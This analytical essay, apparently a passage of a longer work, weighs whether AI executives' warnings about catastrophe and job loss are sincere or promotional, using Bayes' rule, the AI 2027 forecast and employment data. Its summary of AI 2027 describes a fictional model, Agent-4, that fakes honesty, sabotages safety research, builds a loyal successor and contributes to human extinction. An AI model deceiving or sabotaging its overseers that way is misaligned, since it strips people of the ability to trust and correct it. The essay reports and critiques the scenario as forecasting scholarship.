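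Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when the September essay appeared, and a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out less than two weeks after the shares began trading. The timing of these two essays fits promotional intent, but the timing of the 2024 essay does not. A fair test would compare all of Amodei's public statements, hopeful or alarmed, from months when Anthropic was raising money with those from months when it was not. A few famous essays are too small a sample, and critics are more likely to remember the ones that fit their theory.

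### People with nothing to sell

Of the three predictions, the one that people without products should seldom warn fits the evidence least well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer the charge that such warnings are marketing in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website. They say that they and others were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before the companies existed. By their account, they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against building ever larger models. Since the warnings came before the companies, the companies cannot have invented them as publicity.

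Independent advocates such as Yudkowsky and Soares can also benefit from alarm, which can help sell their book and attract donations that their institute depends on. But this motive differs from the one that critics attribute to AI companies, because Yudkowsky and Soares's advice would put those companies out of business if governments followed it.

Other people have been willing to lose something by warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was prepared to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. These sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they vary in size. Hinton was 75 and already famous, so leaving his job was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a mid-career researcher. Kokotajlo's sacrifice was the amount he expected to lose when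 he made the decision, whatever later happened to the shares.

Someone who believes the warnings are promotional could reply that these people are sincere while their former employers merely exploit the same fears. That may be true, but it is a narrower theory about particular executives, and supporting it requires evidence about them.

### Safety as a selling point

Critics have a better argument that does not require anyone to be lying. Warnings help a company build a reputation for caution, which may make it easier to hire people who care about safety and to win customers that cannot tolerate mistakes, such as banks and hospitals. On this view, only some companies would benefit from warning, much as only some carmakers advertise crash tests, so the lack of convergence before 2026 would not be evidence against promotional intent.

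Amodei describes something close to this in the November essay. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He calls this process a "Race to the Top" and considers it a way to make competition improve safety.

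Anthropic's chief executive agrees that safety attracts staff and occasionally customers, though he is talking about safety practices more than warnings. Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) suspects the recruiting evidence is inflated, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention safety regardless of why they applied. If he is right, other companies may be overestimating how much a reputation for safety helps with hiring.

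Dave Karpf offers the most balanced criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei means what he says but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions." As evidence, Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, since they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

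Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. He asks who would pay them. He argues that if they earn much less than the engineers beside them, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the industry pays them as much as the engineers, they will depend on the companies they inspect. Banks have resident supervisors too, but governments require them and can impose fines. Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, though the question of who would pay the evaluators still needs an answer.

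The point about going public is harder to judge. Amodei believes that a careful company does more good at the front of the race, where it can influence the others, and on that view raising money is part of the safety plan. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But his reasoning can justify almost any profitable decision, so decisions in which safety and profit conflicted are better evidence of how much the worry matters.

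Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

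These are real sacrifices if Amodei describes them accurately, but they don't prove that Anthropic fears a catastrophe. Any company would want to stop thieves from copying a model that was expensive to train. Meta also delayed its Muse agent over safety and security, and Zuckerberg does not share Amodei's fears. Such delays are therefore weaker evidence of such fear than they first appear, because companies also make them for ordinary commercial reasons. Mowshowitz, who thinks the dangers are grave, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

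### How much a warning should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a real danger of catastrophe, and then hears someone warn about it. How far the listener should move depends on how much likelier the speaker was to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. This comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

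odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive with some regard for the evidence | 80% | 40% | 18% |
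| An executive who would warn either way | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| An insider who gives up a fortune to warn | 30% | 3% | 53% |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations, 100 are dangerous. The first executive warns in 80 of the dangerous situations and 360 of the 900 safe ones, so 80 of the 440 warnings, or about 18%, are correct. The insider warns in 30 dangerous situations and 27 safe ones, so 30 of those 57 warnings, or about 53%, are correct.

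If warnings are good for sales, the profit motive makes an executive more likely to warn when there is no danger. If it raises the first executive's chance of doing so from 40% to 60%, the listener's belief after a warning falls from 18% to about 13%. If the chance rises to 80%, the warning carries no information and the listener's belief stays at 10%. However strong the motive, it does not push that belief below 10% unless the executive becomes less likely to warn when the danger is real.

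A company that saw a real danger might keep quiet for fear that governments would shut it down, while one that saw none might feel free to make dramatic statements. If the chance of a warning were 20% when AI is dangerous and 40% when it is safe, a warning would lower the listener's belief that AI is dangerous to about 5%. Anyone who treats corporate warnings as a sign that AI is safe needs to argue that companies are more likely to warn when it is safe, not just show that warnings are profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that profit has no bearing on how a superintelligent machine would behave.

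The figure for the insider also depends on the assumption that the insider can tell whether the danger is real. Giving up a fortune is strong evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. If the insider would have been just as convinced in a safe world, the sacrifice should not change the listener's view of the danger. So it matters whether the person who resigns has seen something that outsiders have not.

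Listeners should also be careful about treating several warnings as independent evidence. If four executives had judged independently and each deserved as much weight as the first one in the table, their warnings would together raise a listener's belief that the danger is real from 10% to 64%. The laboratories that agreed within nine hours in September 2026 had all read the same essay and knew about the same break-in, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. Reassurance should be weighed the same way. If Huang would put the risk at 0% whether or not the danger were real, hearing him do so should leave the listener's belief at 10%.

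## The AI 2027 scenario and the premises both sides share

The claim that AI's promoters and those who warn about it share premises does not depend on anyone's motives, unlike the charge that executives warn in order to sell. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good place to look for those premises because the people who wrote this warning had no model to sell. It describes month by month how AI might go from clumsy assistants in 2025 to the extinction of humanity in 2030.

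Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had been prepared to give up his shares to speak freely, wrote AI 2027 with co-authors including Scott Alexander, a blogger who made the text more readable. They wrote that they had "no desire to hype AI," but their group is not completely independent of the industry. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists a team member whose investment firm had invested early in Anthropic.

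### From writing code to losing control

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on AI for speeding up AI research. The argument starts from the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that by March 2027, if the growth kept accelerating, AI could do tasks that take a person years.

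A lot depends on that acceleration. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 blog post from Anthropic, put one of the company's models from early that year at 12 hours. If the length doubled every four months from there, it would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, after about two and a half years, in the second half of 2028.

In the story, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed. Yet its research goes only four times as fast, because other parts of the work, such as running experiments, limit the pace.

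The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded and which published the scenario, calls this factor the AI R&D progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company achieves in one week what would take a week and a half without AI. In the story, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and 50 that September. It applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. Even so, OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task, by December 2027.

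OpenBrain loses control because it trains its models mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and can reward honesty only where it can check the answer. Agent-4 therefore learns to appear honest while pursuing its own goals. Staff become suspicious when adding random noise to the model makes it better at some safety research, which suggests it had been sabotaging the work. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the ending that AI Futures Project wrote first, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. Governments trust this successor with more and more, and in 2030 the system that replaces it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. AI Futures Project also wrote an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

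### Where the two stories separate

A company that wants investors' money tells a story with much the same beginning.

| Step in the scenario | Does a company's growth story need it? | Does the warning need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI handles longer and longer coding tasks | Yes, since customers pay for this | Yes |
| AI automates AI research | Only if the company promises to outrun its competitors this way | Yes |
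| Progress becomes many times faster | No, though it helps to justify a very high share price | Yes, since it leaves people little time to react |
| Superintelligence | Only in the most ambitious versions | Yes |
| AI acquires goals its makers did not choose | No, the story needs the opposite | Yes |
| Safeguards fail and nobody stops the system | No, the story needs the opposite | Yes |

Promoters and warners thus share premises about capability and, to a lesser extent, speed. They disagree about whether the system will do what it is told, since few businesses would hand their work to an AI they expected to turn on them. A company can still warn about loss of control if it also promises to prevent it. Only the growth story requires the company to make money. If competitors copied OpenBrain's models and drove prices down, its investors could lose everything and the catastrophe could still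 happen when the scenario predicts.

The forecasters behind AI 2027 openly use evidence from the AI industry. The scenario opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counted company researchers' continued confidence as weak evidence that automated research was coming soon, and cited the sales of Anthropic's programming tool. In August 2026 AI Futures Project made revenue a formal input to its forecast, along with METR's task lengths and how much AI speeds up programmers. As a result, when an AI company's sales grow faster than expected, the forecast date of the danger moves earlier.

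The speed-up method is simple enough to follow by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programming at a leading company. Kokotajlo assumed that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that AI would replace human programmers once *u* reached 20. The waiting time is then:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives the spring of 2028. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and it gives a wait of 44 months. The date of the warning moves by two and a half years depending on how much one trusts a company's employees to estimate their own productivity. Kokotajlo discounted the staff's estimate, which seems right.

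Other people who worry about AI go further in rejecting company claims. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, put the chance at around 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

None of this makes the shared premises false. But when people who warn about AI rely on a developer's own figures, their agreement with the developer is no better evidence than the developer's word, and somebody else needs to test the claims. For example, a warning based on Anthropic's staff survey does not independently confirm what Anthropic says about its models.

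### Unstated assumptions in academic papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the social effects of technology, looked for such premises in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found the papers in two large academic databases in September 2024, and at least two of them read each paper. Many papers treated AI as a competitor that must eventually beat humans, and used its wins at games such as chess and Go as evidence of general ability. A considerable share defined dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Papers commonly gave calculated probabilities and dates, which the reviewers thought made guesses look precise. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics.

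*AI 2027* has some of these faults. Its table dates each milestone to the month, which looks precise, although the authors thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. They also describe Agent-4 as liking to succeed, though they admit the risk of treating it as a person. But their argument about control requires only that training reward behaviour that looks good to the trainers, not that the machine be conscious. They also considered material limits. They estimated OpenBrain's electricity use and computing costs, and much of their plot is about smuggled chips and the possible blockade of Taiwan.

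Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Even if the arguments in these papers are weak, a better argument for the same danger may have appeared elsewhere, and the reviewers acknowledge that the two databases leave out some scholarship. They are less careful about politics. They say that people close to Vice President JD Vance helped make existential risk central to US policy, but Vance had adopted the accusation that companies used such warnings to obtain favourable rules.

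Their advice to connect speculation to real constraints is sound, and it applies to promoters too. A company that forecasts enormous revenue needs the chips and electricity to earn it.

### AI as a normal technology

In the same month as the scenario, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published "AI as Normal Technology," an essay that rejects most of what AI's promoters and those who warn about it agree on. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades and that people will be able to control it by familiar means. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

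Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that inventing a method, building products on it and getting those products adopted are separate steps, each with its own timescale. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and working routines, which took decades. Similarly, a model's high score on a law exam is weak evidence of how soon it will change legal work, because exams leave out most of what lawyers do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies' growth forecasts and warnings of sudden catastrophe both overestimate the speed of change. They too have a public position to defend, having written the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

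One reply is that slow adoption elsewhere would not delay the scenario's central step. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, about 15 months after the company launched its programming tool. That is very fast adoption, though Anthropic was unusually willing to use its own product.

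Anthropic thinks AI may soon build its own successors, but it also accepts part of the sceptics' case for slow change. In its June post, it concedes that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election, and it expects most people to feel the effects of AI only as fast as such bottlenecks allow.

The disagreement about control is harder to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will not let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. In *AI 2027* the organisations do this and it fails, because Agent-4's successor behaves well for as long as doing so wins it more authority. For this to happen, an AI would have to hide its goals through years of testing, and its makers would have to ignore any evidence of those goals they found. *AI 2027* makes the second condition believable by putting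 the competitor two months behind, but the first is much more speculative.

By late 2026, part of the disagreement about speed was about probabilities. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, expecting a debate. Kokotajlo thought there was a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would lead to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a plan.

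### The forecast against the record

The scenario made predictions with dates, so they can be checked, unlike the promises of deep hype. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The scenario correctly predicted that AI would take over much of the programming at leading companies in early 2026, but wrongly predicted that China would begin to nationalise its AI research by the middle of the year. Its largest numerical error was to predict that the public would care more about AI than a survey showed. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published its failures too.

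Their expected dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians, the dates by which each forecaster thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 they had moved to the end of 2030 and the beginning of 2035. In April both moved their forecasts at least a year earlier because programming agents had improved faster than they expected.

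Newspapers treated the January dates as a retreat. Inc. claimed in a headline that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. Nobody had predicted that, since the deaths in the scenario come in 2030. The authors had chosen 2027 because it was the most likely single year for AGI, which can be well before the median if the forecast also allows for much later dates. They reasonably objected to the coverage, but readers understandably assumed from the title *AI 2027* that the authors expected something to happen that year.

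In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, meaning an AI that a company would fire all its human researchers to keep. They changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any multiple between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end Anthropic would be behind the scenario. The post's subtitle, which said the intelligence explosion looked set to happen in 2027 "after all," was more confident than the forecasts in the post.

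All this evidence concerns capability and speed, the premises that companies share. The premises that only the warning depends on are much harder to check. In the scenario, the world of 2029 is peaceful and prosperous, and most people think the problem of controlling AI has been solved. They have stopped listening to warnings because earlier ones about AI-made bioweapons and disinformation came to nothing. A few calm years would therefore not refute the scenario. Evidence about its last steps has to come from testing whether models deceive their makers, which can be done before anyone hands over control.

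### How much research the models do

The most direct evidence on automated research comes from inside the AI companies. The table gives Anthropic's main figures from June 2026, each of which measures something different.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Staff estimates of their own output, 130 people | 4 times as much as without AI | People tend to overestimate the help they get |
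| Speeding up the code that trains a small model | 52 times faster, against 3 times a year earlier | Depends on how inefficient the original code was |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | 64% of 129 cases | Anthropic picked cases where the researcher had gone off course |

Anthropic disclosed these weaknesses itself. On the last measure, it also tested 127 cases in which the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of them. Another Claude model judged these comparisons.

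In a more realistic trial, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

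An eightfold increase in code is compatible with METR's estimate that progress has only doubled. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If half of the work goes eight times as fast and the other half does not change, the total time falls to 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16 of what it was, so the work goes about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had already found that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

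The same figures can be used to sell Claude to other software companies and to argue that AI may soon escape its makers' control. Anthropic published them to make the second argument, days after filing confidentially to sell shares.

### From a conditional offer to a "global freeze"

In the 4 June post that included these figures, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might become able to design and build its own successors, a process they called recursive self-improvement. They gave no date and wrote that it was "not inevitable." They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. Anthropic expected to use that option if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. No means of verifying a pause existed yet, and Anthropic promised to help develop one. Favaro and Clark thought a pause by a single laboratory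 would accomplish much less.

That day SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, described a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow down as the company's "solution." By the next day some headlines had dropped the conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote for Fortune that the company was urging an industrywide pause. CNN's wire story, Isidore (2026), *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, ran under a headline saying that Anthropic "calls for global freeze on development." That headline also applied "soon" to AI escaping human control, whereas Favaro and Clark had written that self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were ready for, and that it might increase the risk of losing control.

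Other coverage was closer to the original. A second Fortune article, *Anthropic* (2026), said the company wanted its peers to "consider slowing down." Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the sentence about having the option. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter and had reason to exaggerate, but the headline of its *Statement* (2026) said only that Anthropic "considers a pause." Two weeks after the post, however, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reported a warning that AI could improve itself "within two years," a deadline that does not appear in the post.

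The stronger headlines had some basis. Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and that the world did not have decades to build the necessary trust. A reader could fairly conclude that they wanted a pause. But Anthropic had offered to stop only if its competitors stopped too, and "urges a global pause" made that sound like a demand for immediate action. That wording also made the company easier to accuse of hypocrisy, since it went on building models and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's open call for slower development in September was closer to the June headlines than the company's position in June had been.

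## Executives' warnings of mass job loss, 2025 and 2026

Mass unemployment is a smaller disaster than extinction, but executives' forecasts of it are the AI warnings that most resemble a sales pitch, because the same sentence can alarm employees and attract their employers. Many employers would gladly pay for AI that replaces workers, whereas no customer wants AI that may escape human control.

### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

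Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast in an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He expected losses in technology, finance, law, consulting and other fields, and said AI companies had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming." He had spent that day on stage promoting his company's technology. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction, but thought workers were a little better off if somebody warned them.

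In January 2026, Amodei repeated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* but agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He compared AI to farm machinery, which at first did only part of a farmer's work and so made farmers more productive. Even when machines do 90% of a job, he argued, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Farm employment collapsed only after machines could do nearly all the work, and people then moved to factories and offices.

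Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against workers recovering from AI as they did from farm machinery. He argues that AI is advancing much faster, so workers have less time to adapt. It also covers so many mental abilities that it may be good at whatever new jobs appear. When a model can't do part of a job, its developer can train the next model on that part.

These reasons support the direction of Amodei's forecast better than its figures. Nothing in the evidence he offered leads to a half, or to 10% to 20%, so the figures count as hype, though they may still turn out to be right. In the January essay he wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, but later that it would leave them "disrupted", a weaker claim because a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

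Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave a shorter deadline in February 2026. He expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, according to a quotation by the Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport. Suleyman was forecasting what software will be able to do, and employers might take much longer to act on it. UTS (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary criticizing AI hype, exaggerated his claim by describing the period as the time "before our jobs are completely absorbed by AI."

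### Wages as a market

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market", the yearly revenue it would have if it made every possible sale, exceeded $30 trillion. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, the company reportedly based its estimate on all the work that AI models could do. The figure is about equal to the yearly output of the US economy.

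Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, explained the reasoning to Nolan. If a product does all of a person's work, its market is what employers now pay for that work. Suppose a bank pays a junior analyst $80,000 a year and a model can do the whole job. The bank might pay the model's maker up to about $80,000 a year, the salary the analyst could lose.

In his January essay, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. He warned that fortunes on that scale could give a few people control over government, but an investor could read the same numbers as a reason to invest.

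A total addressable market is an estimate of possible sales, not a forecast. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's figure absurd. Brunicki expected professional investors to treat it as a kind of mission statement and make their own estimates, while small investors were more likely to take it at face value. He pointed out that cheaper models built on open-source systems could take much of the business. In that case the analyst could lose the job, as executives had warned, without Anthropic earning much from it.

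### Fear as a sales pitch

In April 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued that such warnings were promotional. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) wrote that technology leaders had talked up the dangers of their own systems since the start of the boom, and had turned to job losses once talk of extinction had become passé. She called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thought it had worked brilliantly, unfortunately for some of the industries and companies considered most vulnerable. A month later, Prof G Media's *Apocalypse No* (2026) blamed the same fear on "people who profit when you're scared."

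Forecasts of mass job loss could plausibly help sell AI. An employer who believes that competitors will soon run their offices with half the staff has a reason to buy AI quickly, before knowing how well it performs. This does not show that executives make such forecasts in order to increase sales.

Newport went further in June in a New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, prompted mainly by Anthropic's post on AI that builds its own successors. He used "doom trolling" for the habit of solemnly describing the harms one's products will cause while acting helpless to prevent them. His examples included Sam Altman's repeated argument that AI's economic damage would require large-scale government support, such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

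Newport condemned the companies whether or not they believe their own warnings. He argued that if they believe their products might wreck the economy or kill everyone, they must stop at once and press other companies to stop. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He suggested that they might want to make their technology look powerful before selling shares, attract engineers, or obtain rules that hold back competitors.

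He gave no direct evidence for these motives. Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’* offers a little evidence from software executive Chongwei Chen, who said he had seen executives openly describe their AI safety posts as "investor catnip." Chen did not name the executives, and his remark was not about job forecasts.

Newport also omits a third explanation, Amodei's belief that a careful company can reduce the harm by taking part. Newport answers that somebody else's wrongdoing does not give a company the right to do something similar. That answer is strong if the harm is extinction but weaker if it is job losses, because someone can expect AI to destroy many jobs and also cure diseases, and conclude that governments should let it spread while supporting the people who lose work.

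He compared the companies to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. The comparison fits job losses poorly, because no buyer wants a truck that catches fire, whereas an employer may buy AI precisely because it can replace staff. This difference gives critics more reason to be suspicious of forecasts of job losses than of warnings of extinction.

### Silence and taxes

Companies that expected large job losses and kept quiet would also face criticism. A reader commenting on *Dear AI Companies*, Newport's own summary of the essay, pointed to fossil-fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and have since been blamed for concealing it. Another reader thought the comparison far-fetched because AI companies use the danger in their marketing. Still, if executives are condemned both for disclosing a danger and for hiding it, they can avoid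 blame only by leaving the business. Newport accepts that conclusion for those who believe their own warnings.

A second reply is that some speakers propose measures that would cost them money. In the 2025 interview, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to the government for redistribution. He said this was not in his economic interest. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, so the tax would take a substantial sum, about $2 billion a year. But every competitor would pay the same rate, and customers might bear part of the tax through higher prices.

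A year later the proposal was more conditional. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a universal basic income might become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opened by reporting that he had called on governments to tax AI companies, and mentioned the condition further down.

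A policy paper that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay shows when the company might have to pay:

| US unemployment | Main proposals | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all adults, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff | Mostly taxpayers, though AI companies' shares could help fund the accounts |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, retraining, rules to slow the pace of job losses | Taxpayers, and AI companies if slower adoption reduces sales |
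| Above historical peaks | Possible taxes on AI use, capital or consumption, possible basic income | Possibly AI companies, among others |

Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the last situation. The company gives up little today by proposing a tax that might apply after unprecedented unemployment, so the proposal is weak evidence of sincerity. Its offer to accept rules on the pace of job losses at 10% unemployment is stronger evidence, because such rules would directly limit how quickly customers could replace staff with Claude. All of Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would be a large sacrifice if they keep the promise, but they could make it without believing the job forecast.

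Planning for job losses can be sensible even if the forecasts are exaggerated. One economist told Platformer that American workers did not deserve to be written off, but also thought the country was woefully unprepared for mass unemployment.

### What has happened to jobs

Some of the best evidence against a rapid collapse came from Anthropic. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, its head of economics, published an essay based on 18 months of the company's research. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that McCrory had found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs included many tasks that people automated with Claude than among other workers. No occupation in the Labor Department's database had all of its tasks handled by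 Claude.

McCrory did find that hiring of young people had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. That matters because Amodei's forecast was about entry-level jobs. Employers can eliminate such jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing juniors who leave or are promoted. The graduates who would have taken those jobs may work in a shop or stay at university, and neither group is counted as unemployed.

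Anthropic's June policy paper described the same weakness, citing Stanford research and the company's own that found weaker employment growth in recent years among entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. McCrory said the labour market as a whole looked healthy, with job openings roughly matching the number of unemployed people and employment among people of prime working age near its highest level in decades. He also noted that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected slower growth through 2034 for some occupations, such as technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff.

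The weaker hiring of young workers fits the forecast, but AI is only a possible cause. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made expansion more expensive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (May 2026) cited Stanford researchers who found that unemployment had risen since 2023 mainly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had grown by more than 18% in a year, even though programming is one of AI's strongest skills.

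Lichtenberg's conclusion that the data undermined the scale and timing of Amodei's original scenario goes too far on timing. Amodei's forecast of one to five years from May 2025 covers May 2026 to May 2030, a period that had barely begun when McCrory wrote. Unemployment would have to more than double to reach even 10%, and nothing suggests that it is about to, but the forecast has not failed yet. The part about entry-level jobs is harder to check because Amodei did not define "entry-level" or state which year's jobs he was counting from.

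McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027, a forecast that people can judge sooner. He too works for Anthropic, which had reason to sound reassuring before selling shares, but he was contradicting his chief executive and relied partly on government data. He conceded that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation.

### A convenient reason for layoffs

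An employer can use a forecast of AI job losses to justify cuts it wants to make anyway. If a company that hired too many people or is losing customers tells investors that AI now does the work, it sounds efficient instead of troubled, and the forecasts make that explanation believable. Journalists then report the layoffs as evidence that the forecasts are coming true, which makes it easier for the next company to give the same explanation.

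In the May article, Axios reported that Coinbase, Block, Pinterest, Shopify and others had tied staff cuts to AI's abilities, and that the layoffs had given "fresh fodder" to people predicting the worst. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 employees in a year when it planned to spend at least $125 billion on AI infrastructure and other investments. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs could offset the cost of AI, and that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any cut. Layoffs made to offset that cost are partly caused by AI, but the dismissed workers' tasks may still need doing.

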